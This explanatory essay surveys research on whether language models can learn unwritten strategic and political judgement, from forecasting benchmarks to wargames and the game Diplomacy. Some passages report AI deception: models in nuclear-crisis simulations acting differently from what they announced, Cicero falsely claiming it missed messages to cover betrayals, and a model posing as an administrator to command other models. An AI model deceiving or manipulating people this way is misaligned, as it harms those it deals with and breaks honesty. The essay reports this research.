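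Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group different guidance, and asked everyone to reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted each novice's score from an expert's score for the same mistake.

| Guidance given to the novices | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
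| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 |
| Drawn by GPT-4o from the exchanges, but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Articulated by experts in interviews | 0.43 |
| Drawn by GPT-4o from the exchanges, in any form | −0.09 |

Novices given the unrestricted guidance from the exchanges scored about half a point higher than those given the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also scored slightly higher than the experts, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 points in the novices' favour to 0.61 in the experts', so the result does not show that the novices had caught up with them.

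GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. To check this, Cho and colleagues had Grok, a model from another company, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also ran a companion experiment in which a model, rather than a person, wrote the replies. Two recent Claude models did every step, and most of the findings held. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths also rated a sample of 40 replies without knowing which guidance had been used. Overall, their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71. Agreement was stronger on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54), so the scoring is least certain on usefulness, which probably matters most to a pupil.

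The novices' gain over the experts' account was almost entirely in caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness. About 60% of the replies written with the guidance from the exchanges began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The framework from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one option in long lists of strategies and intentions. GPT-4o had apparently extracted from the exchanges something that experts often did but barely stressed when researchers asked them about it. In Collins's terms this is relational tacit knowledge, which is easy to state once somebody notices it. In the companion experiment, general teaching tips from two university web pages did about as well overall as the guidance from the exchanges, though they led to less useful replies. Nobody measured whether any pupil learned more maths.

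The study shows that a model can find something useful in experts' behaviour that the experts left out of their own account, though what it found was fairly simple. A whips' office could try the same method on its messages to rebels. That would be harder than with tutoring, where a pupil who gets a sum wrong isn't trying to mislead the tutor and a short written exchange contains nearly everything the tutor had to go on. The method also depends on the model. When Cho and colleagues tried Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, its guidance did not improve the replies.

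In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. Its developers had trained it on past support chats, labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. It suggested replies, which agents could ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the best and most experienced gained almost nothing. This is what one would expect if the assistant passed on habits that the best agents had never taught their colleagues. But it also pointed agents to technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from explicit knowledge that newcomers were slow to find.

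### Chess without the rules

Chess is a cleaner test of learning from records because the records are complete and everyone agrees on who won. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, produced plausible moves after further training on written game records. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on games from the website Lichess for *Transcendence* (2024). The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and the result of each game, without the rules or a picture of the board.

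Zhang and colleagues trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The models therefore learned to play much better than anyone whose games they had seen.

The models outplayed the weak players they learned from because those players make different mistakes. A model trained to imitate them assigns each move roughly the probability that one of them would make it. If the model picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it blunders about as often as they do. If it always picks the most probable move, it is in effect taking a vote among the players, so it avoids blunders that only a few of them would make. Engineers control this with a setting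 called temperature. The closer it is to zero, the more strongly the model favours its most probable choices. Zhang and colleagues found that their models beat the players only at low temperatures, and that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions.

The gain from majority voting can be large. If three advisers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

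A majority vote does not remove errors that most advisers share. Suppose all 101 advisers believe the same falsehood on 30% of questions, and on the rest each is right about 86% of the time. Each adviser is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time, and adding more advisers does not help. When most advisers are wrong about a question, a vote does worse than an adviser picked at random. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because stronger players agree with each other more, in their errors as well as their good moves. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

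### Who writes about what

Politicians surely share many errors, since they read the same newspapers and learn from the same colleagues. In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how a model might still do better than its sources. They invented a world of facts, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered across many possibilities, so the right one was still the most common.

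Abreu and colleagues call the next method selection. Here each expert knows only a few subjects, and the model learns to follow whoever knows the subject in question. It works if the experts write mostly about what they know. For two sources, a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how good a source's answer to a question is, g is the share of the text on that question that comes from that source, and E is the average over questions. In other words, whoever knows more about a subject must also tend to write more about it. Under this condition, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts.

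Law and medicine probably meet this condition fairly well, because lawyers write most of the text on contract law. Politics meets it badly, because the whips who know the most about who is bluffing publish the least, while columnists who were not in the room write about it every day. If columnists write nine-tenths of the text on a rebellion and share a mistaken theory, a model that gives the most common answer will repeat it. The model may do better if asked to answer as a whip would. Andreas's experiment suggests that a model can keep different kinds of author apart, so it may retain the whips' view even when the columnists' view is far more common in the text.

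The last method, generalisation, combines facts that appear only in separate sources. Suppose one historian knows that a minister owed his career to a certain banker, and another knows that the banker secretly opposed a treaty. Someone who has read both can guess why the minister delayed the treaty. Abreu and colleagues tested this with chains of two facts from different experts. Their model completed 34% of the chains, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it wrote out the middle step first. The model was small, and current ones probably do much better. This may be the most promising of the three methods for politics, because knowledge of a political event is usually spread among people who never combined what they knew. Padgett and Ansell did something similar when they mapped a Medici network that no Florentine could see in full. But Abreu and colleagues say that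 their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills, so it does not explain how a model could learn something that its sources do not contain in any form.

### What the record leaves out

All three methods start from what people recorded, and politicians often take care not to record what matters most. Much of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is on tape, because John F. Kennedy secretly recorded his advisers as they argued over how to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But on the decisive evening, 27 October, he met a smaller group, and no recording of that meeting exists. The group agreed to have his brother Robert tell the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if the Soviets kept this secret. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

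Memoirs then made the gap in the record worse. Robert Kennedy's account of the crisis, published in 1969 after his death, denied that there had been a deal. Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, had edited the book. He admitted in 1989 that Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had changed the text. For twenty years, a reader of the book could reasonably conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down. Other insiders were keeping the same secret, so more books would have shared the error, and a majority vote among them would not have removed it.

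The written record is sometimes corrected later, and a model trained today has access to Sorensen's admission. But he made it after most of the politicians who might have used the lesson had retired, and there are presumably other bargains that nobody ever admitted. A model could try asking the people involved. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues had a model recover scattered company know-how by questioning staff, but the staff were simulated and had no reason to lie.

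### Fifty leaders who stood firm

Even an accurate record can mislead a learner who only watches. Suppose 100 leaders each face an ultimatum. Half are in a strong position, with a united party or a powerful army behind them, and half are in a weak one. Each leader knows which position they are in, but the record does not show it.

| Hand | Leaders | Stood firm | Won after standing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
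| Strong | 50 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 38 (76%) |

Anyone who reads these 100 histories will see that leaders who stood firm won 76% of the time. But most of them stood firm because they were strong. If all 100 had stood firm, 45 strong leaders and 10 weak ones would have won, or 55%. Statisticians write the first figure as P(win | firm), the chance of winning given that a leader chose to stand firm, and the second as P(win | do(firm)), the chance of winning if the choice to stand firm did not depend on the leader's strength. A weak leader who relied on the first figure would expect a 76% chance of winning when the actual chance was 20%.

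More cases would not close the gap. With a million leaders in the same proportions, the figure in the record would still be 76%. A language model trained on far more histories than any person could read would therefore make the same mistake with more confidence, unless the text revealed the leaders' hands.

Ortega and colleagues describe a related problem for a model that acts as well as reads. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices isn't given that information, so it learns only that opening a box leads to a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, though its chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence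 of where the prize is.

A political adviser built on a language model could make the same mistake. Suppose a minister asks it to draft a reply to an ultimatum, and it happens to write a firm one. In the table, 40 of the 50 leaders who stood firm were strong. A model that treats its own draft as though an experienced leader had written it would raise its estimate that the minister is strong from 50% to 80%, although her position has not changed. It might then advise her to refuse the next compromise too. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines and found that an imitator that took its own past choices as evidence often settled on the wrong machine. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions."

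### When text gives the reasons

Text sometimes gives the reasons. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion shrinks when the model's observations reveal more of the hidden factor, and disappears when they reveal it completely. If the histories mention each leader's majority in parliament or the state of the army, a model can compare strong leaders with other strong leaders and weak leaders with other weak ones. It will find the 90% and the 20%, and can give each leader the figure that applies. When the minister tells the model how strong she is, its own draft gives it no further evidence of her strength.

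This correction needs enough cases of the right kind. Only ten weak leaders in the example stood firm, and two of them won, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Sensible leaders seldom try what looks hopeless, so the record has the fewest cases of bold moves from weak positions, the moves that people tend to credit to political genius.

A learner can also look for cases in which something other than strength decided whether a leader stood firm. If some leaders stood firm only because a constitution forbade them to give way, they would be a representative mix of strong and weak, and about 55% of them would have won. Experiments deliberately create similar cases, as Broockman's tests of campaign messages did. A model that had read enough results like these could know things about persuasion that the campaign professionals did not. But nobody runs experiments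 on ultimatums between governments.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data can learn which things occur together, but cannot reason about the effects of actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text is full of other people's actions and their results. An experiment still provides evidence about the effects of an action when someone reads about it instead of performing it.

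Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a learner can pick up how to experiment by imitation alone. They trained a network on records of an expert faced with five linked quantities, A to E. The expert first changed each quantity in turn to see how the others responded, then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. In the training records, D never affected E. They then gave the network new systems in which D did affect E, and let it act. It ran its own tests, discovered the link and scored close to the maximum. The political equivalent would be a model that has read how ministers leak a proposal to see who objects, and that does the same before committing itself. The model would learn from text how to probe, but it would still have to probe to learn about the particular people it was dealing with.

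Explanations helped the networks a great deal. In another experiment, the correct object in each training example differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the examples could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one of these features, such as shape, later chose objects by that feature. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with Chinchilla, a large language model trained only to predict text. Given four worked examples of finding out which feature mattered, it could apply the method to a feature that had never mattered in the examples, but only if they included explanations or reasoning.

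This makes political commentary more valuable than Oakeshott allowed, because a diary entry on why a leader refused to compromise may show whether the refusal was strong or merely stubborn, even when the outcome does not. It also makes false commentary more harmful. The networks followed whichever explanation they were given, and a model that learned about the Cuban Missile Crisis from Robert Kennedy's book would have learned the wrong reason for Khrushchev's retreat.

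Lampinen and colleagues warn that their worlds were small and simple, and that learning by acting can be much more effective than learning from records. Their systems also had no way to detect a test and change their behaviour in response, as people can. If a minister leaks a proposal to see who objects, her rivals may recognise the leak as a test and keep quiet.

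## What do tests of strategic judgement in AI models show?

A language model can in principle learn unwritten skills from text, but only a test can show whether it has. Researchers have mostly tested models on tasks only loosely related to politics, because those are easier to score. The best AI systems of 2026 predict events about as well as the best human forecasters. There is less evidence on negotiation and crises, the results are more mixed, and most of them come from older models.

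### Ranking thirty ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of 30 new products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products in advance. All 30 were American technology projects launched after the models' training data ended. The models made their predictions while the fundraising was still under way, so they could not have had access to the final totals.

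Each model predicted which project would raise more in each of the 435 possible pairs. It did this twice per pair, once in each order, in case it favoured whichever project came first. The researchers turned these 870 choices into a ranking and compared it with the amounts the projects eventually raised. They gave the same comparisons to 346 managers recruited online. They also had three investors with MBAs rank the projects under supervision, without access to technology.

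The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no relation to the real ranking and 1 means a perfect match. Several leading models scored above 0.60. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Neither pooling people's judgements nor combining them with a model's beat the best model on its own.

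With only 30 projects, Gemini's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the top performer among many models has usually had some luck. But several models did well, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A better objection is that the human comparison group was not very strong. Most managers who sign up for online studies don't pick ventures for a living, and three investors are too few to represent those who do. Peterson's earlier study with Andy Wu also found that experienced entrepreneurs were bad at predicting even their own delivery dates.

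The result still counts against the claim that a learner with only text cannot reconstruct unstated judgement. Nobody has written down a reliable rule for predicting which pitches will appeal to thousands of strangers, yet the models predicted this better than the people did from the same descriptions. However, Kahneman and Klein would expect a consistent formula to beat an expert on this sort of task, because the cues predict the outcome, but only weakly. The strangers were also not trying to outwit the forecaster, as a political rival would.

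### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tournaments come closer to politics, since some of their questions concern elections, wars and governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that the leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast of the general public.

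By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices, on which AI systems had already caught up in May. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and similar platforms, which more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions, the first AI system to do so.

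Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models, and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a probability. This matters for the argument about text because the system can use the day's news, as a human forecaster would, and does not depend on what its models learned in pretraining.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions. It cautions that the comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty, which becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

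The fullest criticism is *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. It uses figures from April, when superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), was 0.039, and the best AI system's was 0.059. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 20 and 24 percentage points.

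The July result has overtaken these figures, but several of the company's objections concern the design of the test and still apply:

- The superforecasters had many questions and little time in 2024, and they did not work in teams, although research suggests that they do best in teams.
- Developers now know where the data questions come from and can train their systems for them.
- All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and someone else has already decided which questions are worth asking.
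- Some models copy the market. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

*The copier line*, a critique of the July report, follows up the last of these. It compares entries on ForecastBench with the market price each had received. It finds that 442 entries did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A good score on market questions may therefore depend a lot on the people who trade on the market. But the superforecasters did not reliably beat the market either, so this result gives little reason to rate them above the AI systems.

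Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters had been beating bots by a large margin. More recent Metaculus results no longer support that finding.

Metaculus's comparison is more direct than ForecastBench's because each season a team of ten professionals answers some of the same new questions as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means a team of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

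| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares professionals and bots on the 99 questions that both answered in the spring season. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a gap so small that chance could easily have produced it. The best individuals were still human, although their lead was shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

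Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and says that the models are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites an open Metaculus competition in which bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. Stories of profits are weaker evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences, so these stories overrepresent successes, as famous stories about generals do.

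Despite these doubts, a system built from language models can now weigh public evidence about as well as the best human forecasters. That is a high standard, given that Tetlock's political experts barely beat chance. But superforecasters, like the bots, are outsiders who reason from the news, so matching them does not show that the bots could match insiders. None of these tournaments compared a bot's forecast of how many MPs would rebel in a vote with a forecast from a whips' office. Someone with informants, like Stuart Anderson, would probably be much harder to match.

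### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models had to act rather than only forecast, as leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against a copy of itself. Some crises were open-ended and others had a deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. Next, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The choices ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made an action more violent than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

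All three models deceived their opponents, but in different ways. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and described its reputation for this as a tool. GPT-5.2 was mostly honest and restrained in open-ended games, and its opponents learned to exploit this.

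Payne's description of this deception as spontaneous is only partly right. The rules let an announcement differ from an action and required the model to reason about credibility, so deception was an obvious option. But the models chose when to use it, and a human negotiator would recognise Claude's habit of being reliable until the stakes rose.

The models were also fairly good at predicting each other's behaviour. Payne scored every action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, though the models saw only written descriptions of the actions. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Each model's assessment of its rivals' characters largely matched how they behaved.

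These readings were wrong when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game with a deadline, Claude was far ahead with one turn left, and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had turned its reputation into a weapon. But GPT-5.2 may simply have been passive until it was about to lose. It was just as passive in the open-ended games, and lost all four it played against other models.

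Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won six of eight with a deadline. There were few games, and those with deadlines also had different stories, so something other than time pressure may explain the change. Still, Claude did much worse in one kind of crisis than in another that looked similar, which fits David Hugh-Jones's suspicion that strategic skill does not carry over easily.

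The models made no concessions in any of the 21 games, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their actions. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

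A third possibility is that models have learned from a record in which successful leaders seem never to give way, because some concessions were secret at first, such as Kennedy's agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it cannot be the whole one, because Kennedy's concession has long been public.

The results are harder to interpret because no humans played. People might also threaten nuclear war and refuse to concede if they knew they were only playing a game. The win rates only compare the three models with each other, so even Claude could be a poor strategist by human standards. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and examines whether a model might show more restraint in a language whose texts carry different cultural associations.

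In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon pick targets.

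The models were much worse at imitating the experts' discussions. Their simulated players agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the teams did. A model with this flaw would be little help in predicting what a cabinet would do. However, these models are more than two years old, and Payne's much newer ones did distinguish between their opponents. The game was also designed to have no best action, so it could show that the models and experts differed but not which judged better.

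It is equally hard to draw conclusions about real politics from newer simulations. *TradeWar* (October 2026) has models bargain over trade in an invented, anonymous setting, and states that it is not intended to predict events or guide policy.

### Diplomacy against people

The board game Diplomacy tests models against human opponents with whom they must negotiate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets each can keep. Players negotiate in private and can break their promises, and all orders take effect at once. Patel thinks such games mislead us about power, but they at least require players to win cooperation from people who have good reason to distrust them.

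In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy in ordinary English, using a language model and a separate planning program. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Newspapers and magazines concluded that it had mastered negotiation.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested that conclusion in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, which filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good, because it held 99 of the 168 seats. It also usually finished with more supply centres than people who played the same country. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centres, while people averaged 1.0.

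Talking seems to have contributed little to this success. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, with some able to send messages and some not. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, which could easily have been chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

To measure persuasion in the board game Diplomacy, researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took the plans of Cicero, an AI player, from its internal records. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. The software that read the messages made mistakes, and each round of talks lasted only ten minutes, but a gap this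 large is probably real.

People also treated Cicero differently from human players. They knew from the start that a machine was playing, and by the end of a game most could tell which players were Cicero. They reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. They were twice as likely to suspect a message of being a lie if it came from Cicero, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. A human player this reliable might have earned some trust.

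In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes how it handled betrayals. Its developers had trained it to send messages that matched its plans, and a filter blocked messages that would hurt its position. When it was about to betray another player, any honest message would have hurt its position, so it went silent. On the next turn it often apologised and said that it had not seen the other player's message in time. Many players believed this and kept working with it.

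Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from records of human games, in which people often use it after failing to reply. If so, Cicero learned a small political skill from those records, and enough players had used the excuse that no handbook needed to recommend it. But Zijlstra adds that the excuse worked only if Cicero didn't repeat it to the same person. A human player would probably have known this without having to test it.

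In 2022 Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game without messages between players. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it moved into his territory, then seemed to make amends by repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need it. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself exposed, and Diplodocus attacked. In another game, playing England, it abandoned its whole homeland and later took it back. Zijlstra has since copied some of its strategies, but others still feel too risky to him even when he thinks they would improve his average result. Dharna and colleagues suggest that experienced people keep a margin of safety that such systems give up for a better average result.

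Cicero and Diplodocus were both prepared specifically for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested general-purpose models with no training in the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3, one of the two strongest, stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew, which is when other players usually turn hostile.

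Models tended to leave their units where they were, so Duffy and colleagues forcefully told them to attack. Devstral-Small then went from winning three games out of ten to winning nine. A poor score on a test like this may therefore show what a model does by default rather than the most it can do.

The study is less informative about persuasion, because the models were persuading other models. A model playing Turkey, which all the others regarded as an enemy, had one round of talks to improve its relations with them. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Relations shifted most when the model pretended to be an administrator and commanded the others to obey, a trick that few human diplomats would fall for.

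*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines how models negotiate rather than whether they win. The researchers took 1,000 rounds of talks from games between people and had three fairly small models, from the Llama and Magistral families, write one player's reply. Another model labelled the tactics in each message. The three models shared personal thoughts and reassured other players less than people did. Further training on messages from players who were gaining ground made the models' tactics more like people's, especially in building rapport, complimenting and apologising, but they still found reassurance and sharing personal thoughts harder.

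In the human games, players who used these tactics tended to gain more supply centres, but the link was modest. Causation may also partly run the other way, since a player who is doing well has more allies to reassure. Li and colleagues showed that a model can learn from transcripts to sound more like a good negotiator, but a reassuring message helps only if the other player believes it, and they did not test whether the retrained models won more often.

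### Advice to people in politics

Campaigns and legislatures already use AI models for some work. Much of it is writing, which is easier to test than deciding what to do. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, published in 2025, reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's messages on American political issues were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

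In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the text of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining each one. Another model rated how closely the results matched the real memoranda, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. All did best on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law. They did worst on bills with a particular local motive, such as one that set aside money for a single religious institution.

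Lucau and Voicu conclude that models lack the context to explain unusual bills and make up plausible reasons instead. The argument from tacit knowledge predicts this, but the test cannot establish it. A memorandum gives the reasons a bill's sponsors are willing to publish. If the real reason for funding the institution was a favour to a coalition partner, a model that guessed this would have lost marks. Scores also rose with answer length, and the three highest-scoring models wrote about twice as much as the others.

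The study's finding about errors is more useful to a working politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. A legislator's assistant with ten minutes to read such a memo would probably notice that it was well organised and miss the mistakes. No legislators or assistants took part in the study, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

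In *Can AI Actually Make Strategic Decisions for Your Campaign Right Now?* (Campaigns & Elections, 2025), campaign professional Caitlin Huxley describes asking a model for ten ways to reach voters in a district full of apartment buildings. Huxley had already tried some of the suggestions and thought others foolish. The list included taking residents to the polls, although large apartment complexes are often polling places themselves, and putting up signs, although residents have no yards. After Huxley explained what was wrong with each idea, the model produced one that seemed worth trying: texting residents personalised videos inviting them to a nearby event.

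Huxley blames the weak suggestions on the model's lack of experience and on the poor quality of what people have published about campaigns. This is a practitioner's version of the argument that text lacks the necessary knowledge. But the model had only a two-sentence description of the problem, and a human consultant from another state might have suggested much the same. Most of what the model lacked was not tacit, since Huxley could type it out in a few minutes and the suggestions then improved. The harder skill was knowing which ideas to reject. It's unclear how good Huxley's verdicts were, because nobody tried the rejected ideas, and campaign professionals in Broockman's study were poor judges of which messages would work.

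### Acting on a forecast

Forecasting tournaments can't test all the judgement that a decision requires, because they can't score predictions about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. For example, a minister deciding whether to hold a vote this week or next month needs to know her chance of winning in each case. She can hold the vote only once, so nobody will find out how accurate the forecast for the other date was.

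People also change their behaviour in response to a forecaster who acts on a prediction. A rebel who learns that the whips have counted on his loyalty may demand more for his vote, whereas Tesla does not deliver fewer cars because a bot has predicted its deliveries. In Payne's games, Claude had the smallest average error in predicting its opponents but lost every game with a deadline that it played against GPT-5.2. An opponent can exploit anyone who relies on its past behaviour by acting consistently until a decisive moment and then changing course.

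The tests differ in how much of this they include.

| Test | What the AI system did | Who could respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Csaszar and colleagues | Ranked ventures | Nobody |
| Metaculus | Gave probabilities for public events | Nobody |
| Payne | Led a country through a crisis | Another model |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Negotiated and moved armies | People who knew a machine was playing, and copies of itself |
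| Lucau and Voicu | Wrote official reasons for bills | Nobody |

None of these tests had lasting stakes. Payne's longest games ended after 40 turns, and a game in Wongkamjan's study took about three hours. Those players might never meet again, so a betrayed player had little chance of revenge. Cicero's excuse about the missed message worked because few players heard it twice. In a parliament, members who were given the same excuse would soon find out by talking to each other.

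Private information was also scarce in these tests. Forecasters on both sides worked from public sources. Diplomacy players could all see the whole board, and their only secrets were their plans and what others had told them. No player knew that another was ill, in debt or about to change jobs. Such facts might let an insider beat a model by a wide margin, or a model given the same facts might do better than the insider. A whips' office could test this by giving a model its notes before each vote and comparing the model's count with its own.

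The crisis games, like Diplomacy, gave every player power from the start. These tests can measure how well a model uses the power it starts with, but not whether it could have gained that power from people who were free to ignore the model.

Wongkamjan's study is the only one in which people knew they faced a machine, and its evidence is mixed. Cicero won most of its games, but people lied to it more than to each other and were less likely to follow its suggestions than each other's. Cicero dates from 2022, and none of these Diplomacy or crisis tests used the leading models of late 2026, which may be much more persuasive. But people who had played against Cicero before were better at spotting it, and members of a parliament would have years to learn a model's habits.

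## Can practice supply what text leaves out?

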